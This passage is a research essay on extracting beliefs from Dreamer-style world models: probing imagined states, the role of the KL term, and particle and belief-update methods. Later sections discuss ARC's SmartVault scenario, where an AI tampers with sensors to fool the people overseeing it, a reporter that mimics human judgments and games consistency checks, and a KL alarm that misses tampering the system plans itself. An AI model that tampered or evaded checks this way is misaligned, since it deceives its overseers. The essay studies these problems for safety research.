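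The paper's abstract concludes that, because the probe stayed the same, the transition model must be losing the information. (The transition model is the part that imagines forward: the memory update and the prior.) But keeping the probe the same is exactly what allows another explanation. The probe learned from observed states, and it may read imagined ones badly. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the gap after $k$ steps is

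$$w^\top\big(\mu_k^{\text{obstacle}} - \mu_k^{\text{clear}}\big),$$

where each $\mu_k$ is the average state of one group. The gap shrinks if the two averages move closer together, which would usually mean a loss of information. It also shrinks if the difference between them turns towards a direction that the probe doesn't read. A turn of about 64 degrees would produce the full 57% drop even if the averages stayed equally far apart. The actual probe had a hidden layer, so this is only an illustration, but the same problem applies.

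The paper acknowledges this possibility and gives two arguments against it. The first is that a fixed mismatch between observed and imagined states would lower the score once, whereas the score kept falling. But the mismatch could vary, because every imagined step starts from a state that may already be unusual. The second is that the largest drop, 47% of the total fall in the gap, came at the first step, as one would expect if the transition model loses information at every step. But the states also change from posterior to prior at the first step, so a probe that transfers badly should also produce a drop there.

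Sampling can also lower a probe's accuracy, even when the model is perfect. When a model of the kitchen imagines opening the fridge, it has to draw the contents at random from its belief. Like the guess on the tenant's note, that draw is right only 82% of the time, so a probe that scored 90% on the memory scores 82% in imagination, although the model has lost no information. Averaging the probe's output over many imagined futures from the same starting point would restore the 90%.

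The driving study also had no labels for the imagined steps. If the planned actions took the car past the obstacle, a lower score at later steps could be correct. The paper recommends training a new probe on imagined states as the clean test, which would require such labels.

The result is less informative about hidden facts because the obstacle was probably in view when the test began. The obstacle detector was also trained together with the world model, so its loss pushed the encoder to represent obstacles. The score of 0.85 on observed states therefore doesn't show what the KL and reconstruction terms would have preserved by themselves.

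The study also tested whether the planner's uncertainty measure, the disagreement among five networks that each predicted the next state, could detect the problem. The measure was no better than chance at telling sequences with obstacles from those without (AUC 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15). Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided none of nine obstacles, but that test removed six driving aids at once. All the results come from a single trained model. They show that this obstacle signal became unreliable in imagination, but the transition model is only one possible cause.

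### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Biased Dreams* that imagined states themselves go wrong. They tested RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical latents on four control tasks, training each five times. They let each model imagine 50 steps and ran the same actions in the simulator. A decoder translated the imagined states into body positions, which they compared with the real ones. The errors grew over the rollout.

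Berger and colleagues also measured the disagreement among five networks trained to predict the next latent state. When a rollout began in a familiar state, disagreement stayed low while the errors grew. Disagreement started high in rollouts that began in an unfamiliar state, but it soon fell to the same low level even though the errors remained.

Berger and colleagues think this happens because the RSSM's imagined states drift towards regions that were common in training. For example, a rollout might start with a robot in an unusual fall and soon reach a state that represents normal running. All five networks were trained on plenty of running, so they make similar predictions about what comes next. Their agreement shows that the next step is familiar, but not that the robot could have gone from the fall to running. Berger and colleagues support this explanation with two-dimensional plots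 of the latent states, which they describe as qualitative evidence.

Their decoder was trained together with the RSSM, so it might also misread imagined states. But the positions it decoded were accurate for predictions one step ahead of familiar observed states, so it can read at least some states from the prior. If longer rollouts do drift towards familiar regions, the decoder should work reasonably well there too, but the imagined states it reads could still describe the wrong situation.

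The predicted rewards were also too high in long rollouts, though accurate one step ahead. The familiar states in these tasks seem to be the successful ones, because a trained agent spends much of its time succeeding. A policy trained on imagined rollouts could therefore become overconfident.

The effect appeared both in the Gaussian models, which used the ordinary KL term, and in the categorical ones, which used KL balancing. So balancing did not prevent it, at least with categorical latents. Either way, the KL term makes a one-step comparison, which doesn't correct a state that has already drifted for 20 steps. Berger and colleagues suspect the cause is how this kind of model learns its dynamics, but they did not test this by varying the KL term.

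Bao's pendulum provides a test that doesn't depend on a probe reading imagined states correctly. The energy-like quantity stayed nearly constant in observed states but drifted in imagination, so Bao pushed each imagined state back towards the quantity's starting value. If the drift were only a reading error, this correction shouldn't improve the predicted images. It lowered their error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models, while similar corrections based on random quantities usually raised it, although 3 of 20 random corrections did better in one model. Some of the loss in imagination is therefore real, although correcting it helped only slightly.

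Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared latents predicted without observations with the latents the same model computed after receiving them. On the cart-and-pole task, DreamerV3's predictions ten steps ahead accounted for 95% of the variance when it learned from the simulator's state and 64% when it learned from images. When the image-based model was also given the true velocities, the figure fell to 38%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the velocities reached the posterior but not the prior, which may have created a mismatch between the two. Giving the encoder a hidden variable is evidently not enough to make the prior predict it well.

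In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested ground friction, which takes longer to become evident. They gave a released DreamerV3 model of a two-legged walker five observations at each of 13 friction levels and let it imagine 64 steps. As friction fell, the real walker's reward dropped from about 650 to about 200, and its motion departed further from a constant-velocity path. The imagined motion showed no measurable response to friction. But Schäfer and colleagues note that five observations cover less than one stride, so they may have contained almost no evidence about friction, which would make it an untraced fact in this test.

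World models can also lose small details. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* describes a DreamerV3 world model in which the ball sometimes disappeared during imagined games. A new policy trained entirely inside the frozen model scored −20.9 in the real game, where the lowest possible score is −21, while the original agent scored −5.5. The original agent may have done better because its world model kept learning from new games, and a test with DreamerV3 supported this explanation.

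Like the small lamp, the ball covers few pixels and contributes little to the reconstruction loss. A further experiment added a separate loss for reconstructing the ball. Policies trained on images from the resulting DreamerV3 models averaged a game score of −13.4, compared with −19.2 without the extra loss. The extra loss changes the same trade-off as a lower KL weight would, but it raises the benefit of recording a detail instead of reducing the penalty. However, the experiment measured only game scores, and the ball is usually visible.

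### Studies that vary the KL term

Kuo and colleagues came closest to measuring how the KL term affects beliefs. In their main agents, a recurrent encoder outputs a distribution over a small latent. The encoder is trained to predict the next observation and reward, while a KL term constrains the latent. They removed the KL term and measured how accurately a network could map the latent to the correct belief. The error rose by 0.024 for the two slot machines and by 0.235 on a harder task, where the agent could pay to learn which of ten options was best.

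If the KL term had mainly stripped out information about the belief, removing it should have made this mapping easier, so the result counts against the filter view on these tasks. But agents trained without the term may have kept the information and encoded it in a way that was harder to map. On slot machines whose payout rates changed over time, the reverse mapping, from belief to latent, improved slightly without the KL term. These agents are not RSSMs, and comparing them with and without the term doesn't show what it does at the weights Dreamer uses.

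*The Latent That Never Was* (2026) varies the KL weight in a robot imitation-learning policy with a sampled latent, training one model at each of five weights from 10 down to 0.001. Even at the lowest weight, the KL was only about 0.002 nats, so the latent carried almost no information. Perhaps the rest of the network could predict the robot's actions without it. This policy isn't a world model, and the experiment did not probe for hidden facts.

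Holeček and Lisý varied both of DreamerV3's KL weights in their poker experiment but did not probe the model's memory for the cards later in the game.

None of these studies varies the KL weight in an RSSM and then probes for a fact that the current observation doesn't show. Such an experiment would have to change DreamerV3's two weights separately. If the filter view is right, restraining the posterior more strongly should eventually make even a powerful probe of the memory fail. If the tracking view is right, training the prior more strongly should improve the probe's score. And if the KL term leaves the code undetermined, a linear probe's score could change from one training run to the next while a powerful probe's score stayed the same.

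All the models would need to learn from the same recordings, since an agent with a different KL weight would also behave differently and collect different data. The Memory Maze recordings would suit this well, because they already include the positions of walls and objects that are no longer in view.

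## What this means for extracting a world model's beliefs

To read an RSSM's belief, you have to choose which variable to read, and published descriptions differ on which one holds the belief. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ the agent's belief. Murphy treats the memory $h_t$ as the belief and compares the latent to a "random effect", a fresh random variable at each step that helps generate the observation, so that the memory doesn't have to store every detail. *ELVIS* uses the pair $(h_t, z_t)$.

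### Which variable is the belief

In the kitchen model whose latent records the carton, the memory does not yet contain the carton while it is in view, because the RSSM computes $h_t$ before the observation arrives. A probe on the memory alone would give 50%. A minute later, when the tenant is looking at the closed fridge door, the carton is in the memory, but the latent may hold nothing about the milk, so a probe on the latent alone could also give 50%. A probe on both the memory and the latent can give the correct 90% both times, so it is the safest choice.

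Even the pair only encodes a belief, so a researcher still has to work out how to convert it to probabilities. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (2018) calls a vector of this kind a surrogate for the belief. An RSSM doesn't output an explicit belief state, but *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a design with one, which the policy can query without proposing an action first.

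### Why one sampled latent is not enough

An RSSM passes only a single sample of the latent to the rest of the model. If the encoder assigns 90% probability to "gone", the sample is either "gone" or "left", and neither value reveals the 90%. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier method for training a policy on a sampled latent state, which they call suboptimal because one sample then represents the whole distribution.

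The fix is to draw many samples, read the ball's position from each, and count how often each position occurs. With 100 samples, the estimate of a 90% belief has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Averaging the latents themselves can blend two possibilities into a state that never occurs, like the ball that ended up in the middle. Counting also preserves connections between facts, such as whether the flatmate tends to be out when the milk is gone.

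Averaging can still fail if the model has learned the wrong dynamics. In the worked example, one model carried a sampled guess about the milk instead of the carton. The results below come from reading that model in different ways on a morning with a carton, when the correct belief is 90%.

| What the researcher reads | Result |
|---|---|
| One sampled guess | "Gone" nine times in ten, "left" once in ten |
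| The share of many guesses that are "gone" | 90% |
| The prior for the open fridge, after one guess | 82% or 18% |
| The average of that prior over many guesses | 75.6% |

The last figure is $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.18$. Extra samples can't correct this model's mistaken assumption that the milk sometimes changes between the two steps. Resampling only the latest latent wouldn't help either, because the memory would still contain the old guess. If the memory holds the carton instead, the prior for the open fridge is 90% in a single pass. When the memory stores evidence rather than guesses, reading it directly takes less compute and is more accurate than sampling.

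### Keeping several hypotheses

A particle filter carries several samples forward, each with its own memory, so that they can represent competing histories. When an observation arrives, the filter weights each particle by

$$w = \frac{p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\; p(z_t \mid h_t)}{q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)}.$$

This is the one-step version of the ratio inside the logarithm in the ELBO derivation, and it corrects for encoder errors. Suppose an overconfident encoder gives 99% to "gone" after the carton appears. Each "gone" particle then has weight $0.9 \times 0.5 / 0.99 \approx 0.45$, and each "left" particle has weight $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.01 = 5$. On average, the "gone" particles contribute 0.45 and the "left" particles 0.05, which restores the 90% for "gone". But only one particle in a hundred is "left", so the filter needs many particles to get a stable answer.

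*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) added particles to a DreamerV3 agent with Gaussian latents, using them only during imagination. The agent had to escape three predators that switched at random between chasing and intercepting it, and a perfect score was zero. With two particles, it averaged −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the best ordinary agent. Both scores varied by about 0.7 to 0.8 between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The best version with four particles scored −9.43, and one with eight scored −26.84.

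Wong suggests that two particles suited a game with two predator strategies. The agent can also see everything in the game, so the particles represented uncertainty about the future rather than about hidden facts.

No observations arrive during imagination, so Wong's full method kept the particles with the highest predicted value and the most disagreement among several copies of the prior. This selection also makes beliefs harder to read from the particles, because those chosen for high value are no longer a fair sample of what the model predicts. If a researcher used them to estimate whether the diamond in a vault was safe, the estimate would be biased towards the outcome the agent preferred.

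### The SmartVault

The diamond example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A hypothetical AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve of.

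Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that can generate such a video must somehow have inferred that the tampering would happen. They want to train a *reporter*, a model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

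The natural training method is to collect cases that people understand, have them answer questions, and train the reporter to match. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and answers from that.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and actions, and gives that answer.

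The reporters give the same answers whenever people are right. They differ in the cases that matter, when tampering would fool a person. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces them.

Preferring a simple reporter doesn't reliably favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. Imaginary people in this world can see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects. A direct translator has to store the cell pattern of every object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict objects grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator could be the simpler program.

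ARC summarises the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A researcher probing an RSSM faces a milder version of this problem because the simulator supplies correct labels for the milk. In the SmartVault, nobody has correct labels for the hardest cases.

### A predictor with a prior and a posterior

Most of the report treats the predictor abstractly, but a section called "Generative modeling details" makes it a variational autoencoder. Write $x$ for the video before the actions, $a$ for the actions and $y$ for the video afterwards. The predictor has a prior $p(z \mid x, a)$, a posterior $q(z \mid x, a, y)$ and a decoder $p(y \mid z)$. The standard bound for it is

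$$\ln p(y \mid x, a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, a, y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x, a)\big).$$

This resembles one step of an RSSM, with $x$ and $a$ in place of the memory, but differs in two important ways. The encoder receives the entire later video, so this predictor has no conditioning gap. The decoder receives only $z$, so the latent has to contain everything needed to draw that video, whereas an RSSM can leave part of it in the memory.

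The pseudocode in the report doesn't match this bound. It samples $z$ from the prior rather than the posterior before scoring the later video, and it puts the prior first in the KL divergence. With the loss as written, the reconstruction term would never reach the encoder, and the encoder could minimise the KL term by copying the prior. The latent would then summarise the earlier video and the actions, but contain nothing about how events turned out. This is almost certainly a slip, since Christiano and colleagues describe the loss as the standard variational bound and explain it as comparing what the model expects with what it thinks happened. The rest of this discussion uses the standard version.

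The reporter receives a question and a latent sampled from the posterior. Its loss depends on how highly a person rates its answer. The KL term trains the predictor and doesn't appear in the reporter's loss, so it could favour either kind of reporter only by changing what the latent contains.

### What the KL term contributes

Suppose plan A protects the diamond, and plan B replaces it with a perfect fake. Both produce the same video. Because the prior receives the actions, it can predict with certainty whether a swap will happen. If the latent has a variable for the swap, the prior and the posterior agree on its value, so it adds nothing to the KL term, however heavily the term is weighted. The term therefore doesn't penalize a predictor for encoding tampering that follows from the planned actions.

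The training loss gives no reason to include the swap either. A latent that describes only the video has the same reconstruction loss and the same KL term as one that also includes the swap, but it is identical for plans A and B, so no reporter that reads only this latent could tell the plans apart. The predictor may have computed the swap somewhere inside its prior network without the result ever reaching $z$. In the worked example's terms, the swap is an idle fact, but it becomes a useful one if some recordings continue until a jeweller examines the stone.

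A reporter could avoid this problem by reading more than the latent. One training method that Christiano and colleagues propose gives the reporter the earlier video, the actions and the random noise used to sample the latent. A researcher could also give it the activations inside the prior network. Both options provide more information but also leave more ways to build a human simulator.

Tampering that happens by chance is different. If a thief swaps the diamond 10% of the time and the video shows it, recording whether the swap happened adds an average of 0.325 nats to the KL term. As with the small lamp, recording it has to improve reconstruction enough to offset this increase. A stronger KL term would first stop the model from recording events that leave only faint traces in the video, such as a swap by a careful thief. If the swap leaves no trace at all, the posterior stays at 10% and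 adds nothing to the KL term.

The KL term also doesn't favour a code that a direct translator could easily read, because relabelling the latent leaves the divergence unchanged. Compression may not help either, even though a smaller latent has less room for irrelevant detail. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a related proposal in which a separate network compresses the predictor's state so that a reporter could answer many questions but couldn't tell what a person would believe. In ARC's counterexample, the most compact summary might come from simulating a person, because that discards everything a person wouldn't understand. ARC is unsure whether a network could compute such a summary efficiently.

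### Reporting on futures that have not happened

The reporter trains on posterior latents, which contain information from the later video. But the SmartVault has to query the reporter before acting, when that video does not exist yet. As *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* points out for driving, only the prior is available during planning. A reporter that is accurate on posterior latents may therefore fail on latents imagined from the prior. This is an inference from how the two kinds of latent arise, and no one has measured it for an ELK reporter.

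*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a close parallel in an RSSM for a simulated lunar lander. All the model's output networks train on posterior states, so the reward head learns to read a reward after the encoder has received the resulting observation. In imagination, it has to work without that observation. The driving study and *Biased Dreams* give further reason for concern, though neither tested a reporter of this kind.

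Here the KL term does something useful. Let $r(z)$ be the probability that the reporter gives for some answer, and let $\bar q$ be the posterior averaged over the possible later videos. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, gives

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar q}[r(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r(z)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)}.$$

The divergence on the right is the mismatch part of the average KL term. If training removes the mismatch, the reporter gives the same average answer on latents from the posterior as on latents from the prior. In the earlier kitchen example, the averaged posterior was 50% and a poor prior was 80%, which gave a mismatch of 0.223 nats. For that mismatch, the inequality allows a difference of up to 33 percentage points, and the actual difference is 30.

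This guarantee covers only one step, and imagined rollouts can drift over many. DreamerV3's floor can leave a mismatch of up to 1 nat, which would allow a difference of 71 points. Training also reduces only the average mismatch over recorded actions. If one recording in 10,000 contains a certain kind of tampering, a mismatch of 1 nat on that recording raises the average by 0.0001 nats. A planner that searches for unusual actions may find those where the prior is least accurate.

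Training the reporter on imagined latents would help, but they are hard to label. Suppose a model imagines opening the fridge and samples a future with milk in it, but the milk is actually gone. If the trainer uses the real outcome as the label, the best reporter ignores the sample and always gives the 90% chance of milk that follows from the memory, so it no longer describes the future the model imagined.

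In one proposal by Christiano and colleagues, the decoder turns the imagined latent into a video, and a person answers questions about it. The label then describes the same future as the latent. But it is only as accurate as the person's judgment of the video, so tampering that fools the person would also make the label wrong.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest running the reporter on many imagined latents, counting its answers, and checking whether the resulting probabilities are consistent with each other. In their example, the predictor has learned that plans containing a certain harmless-looking step lead to tampering 49% of the time and actually protect the diamond 1% of the time. People don't understand the step, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider tampering and real protection equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report tampering in 25% of imagined futures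 and a safe diamond in another 25%, but almost never both together. A direct translator's answers would not conflict in this way.

A suspicious pattern like this could expose a human simulator. But Christiano and colleagues also describe how a bad reporter could pass the check by predicting which patterns it tests for and adjusting its answers to remove them.

### Training on the true state

When a simulator can supply the environment's true state, researchers can train a belief directly. The Wasserstein Belief Updater (Avalos et al.) first uses those states to learn a compact model of the environment, then trains a second network to update a belief over the compact states. The second network's target is the standard recursive belief update, with the learned model in place of the real environment.

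This network's training loss is also a KL divergence, but it compares the network's belief with the result of Bayes' rule. It is zero only when the update is correct under the learned model, whereas an RSSM's KL term can be zero even when the belief is wrong. The policy receives the parameters of the whole belief distribution instead of a sample, and training the policy can't alter the belief.

Avalos and colleagues prove that if their losses are small, a policy's values in the learned model and in the real environment are close on average. They also prove that histories with similar beliefs have similar values. These guarantees concern rewards, so they don't ensure correct answers to a person's questions. In a card task where the agent had to name the suit it saw eight steps earlier, theirs was the only one of three methods to show medium- to long-term memory. On a cart-pole task with hidden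 velocities, an ordinary recurrent agent learned faster than theirs, though the final scores were similar. They did not compare their method with Dreamer, and they expect handling images to take a lot of computation.

*Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents a belief as a set of samples. In its main example, one of three boxes contains a reward of 1. The agent can give up 0.2 reward to ask a sphinx, which reveals the right box for one step. Asking and remembering earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.33 on average. The hint doesn't improve predictions of the next observation or reward, so training a model on those predictions creates little immediate pressure to retain it. But the hint immediately improves predictions of the true state, which includes the right box.

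Their method, Believer, has three stages. An encoder compresses the true state, keeping what affects rewards and dropping what the agent can already see. A variational autoencoder then learns to generate likely encodings from the history, and a policy receives a set of these samples. Believer was the only method they tested that still learned to ask the sphinx when the penalty for asking rose to 0.3. A sequential autoencoder trained to predict observations and rewards, which they compare to PlaNet, did no better than guessing in the standard version of the task.

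The samples were also easy to read. In a version with two-dimensional encodings, they formed a separate cluster for each box after a hint and spread over all three clusters when the agent had not asked for one. Counting the samples in each cluster would give the belief.

But Believer's encoder would be risky in the SmartVault. If the reward depends on the camera image, a perfect fake earns the same reward as the real diamond, so training doesn't require the encoder to preserve the difference. More generally, both methods assume the true state is available in training. Developers could simulate many kinds of tampering and label them correctly, but not the kinds they haven't thought of.

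### Pinning down the code

Another possible remedy is to prove that training leads to a readable code. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that, in a model trained only on observations, nothing fixes what the latent means. That is why its agent never has preferences about latent states. An *identifiability* theorem gives conditions under which this freedom nearly disappears. In a typical result, any two models that give the same probabilities to all possible data must have latents that differ only by a simple map, such as

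$$z' = Az + b,$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix. A linear probe that works on one model would then have an equally good counterpart for the other.

Whether the data can determine a latent's axes depends on what we assume about its distribution. Suppose the latent has two independent coordinates with standard Gaussian distributions. Their joint distribution is a round cloud, so rotating it by 45 degrees changes nothing. A decoder can undo the rotation, so the data can't determine which pair of axes is right. If each coordinate is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the distribution fills a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square on its corner, so requiring the coordinates to be uniform and independent rules that rotation out. With flexible nonlinear decoders, theorems about recovering the axes need further assumptions, for example about how the latent changes over time.

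Many identifiability theorems also assume that the observation determines the latent, which by definition isn't true of hidden facts. A theorem could still cover a fact such as velocity, which a sequence of observations might determine even though a single image doesn't. But if a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same data, no theorem about the data can distinguish them. Even a theorem that applied would describe the best possible model, not the one that training finds, and someone would still have to match the latent's coordinates to human concepts.

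One could instead require the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the world changes slightly, as Sam Marks proposed to ARC. A human simulator would break this rule when a thief's screen became just fast enough to escape the camera, because its answer would jump from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where adding "not" changes the state only slightly but reverses its meaning. DreamerV3's categorical latents raise a similar problem, since switching one class could mean a small movement or a missing diamond.

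### The KL value as an alarm

Developers can also monitor the value of the KL term. A high value means that an observation moved the model's state far from what its memory predicted. The value doesn't depend on how the latent encodes information, so developers need no probe or human labels to use it.

The KL value measures the size of a surprise, not its content. If the memory gives 90% to "gone" and the tenant finds milk, the KL is 2.303 nats. It would be the same if the memory gave a 10% chance that the fridge light was broken and it was. Looking at each latent variable separately might show which one changed, but someone would still have to work out what that variable represents. Aadithiyan's probe of DreamerV3's memory has the same limit, since it can detect recent surprise but can't identify the cause.

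This kind of alarm also needs a baseline. Otherwise a television in the background could set it off in every frame. In DreamerV3, the alarm should use the divergence before the one-nat floor, since the floor gives all divergences below one nat the same value.

Using KL as an alarm has a more serious limitation in the SmartVault. The KL value exists only after an observation arrives, so it can't help anyone choose between plans in advance. The alarm could catch a thief the predictor didn't foresee, but if the system itself carries out a plan to swap the diamond and the camera shows what the predictor expected, the alarm wouldn't go off because the KL would stay low.
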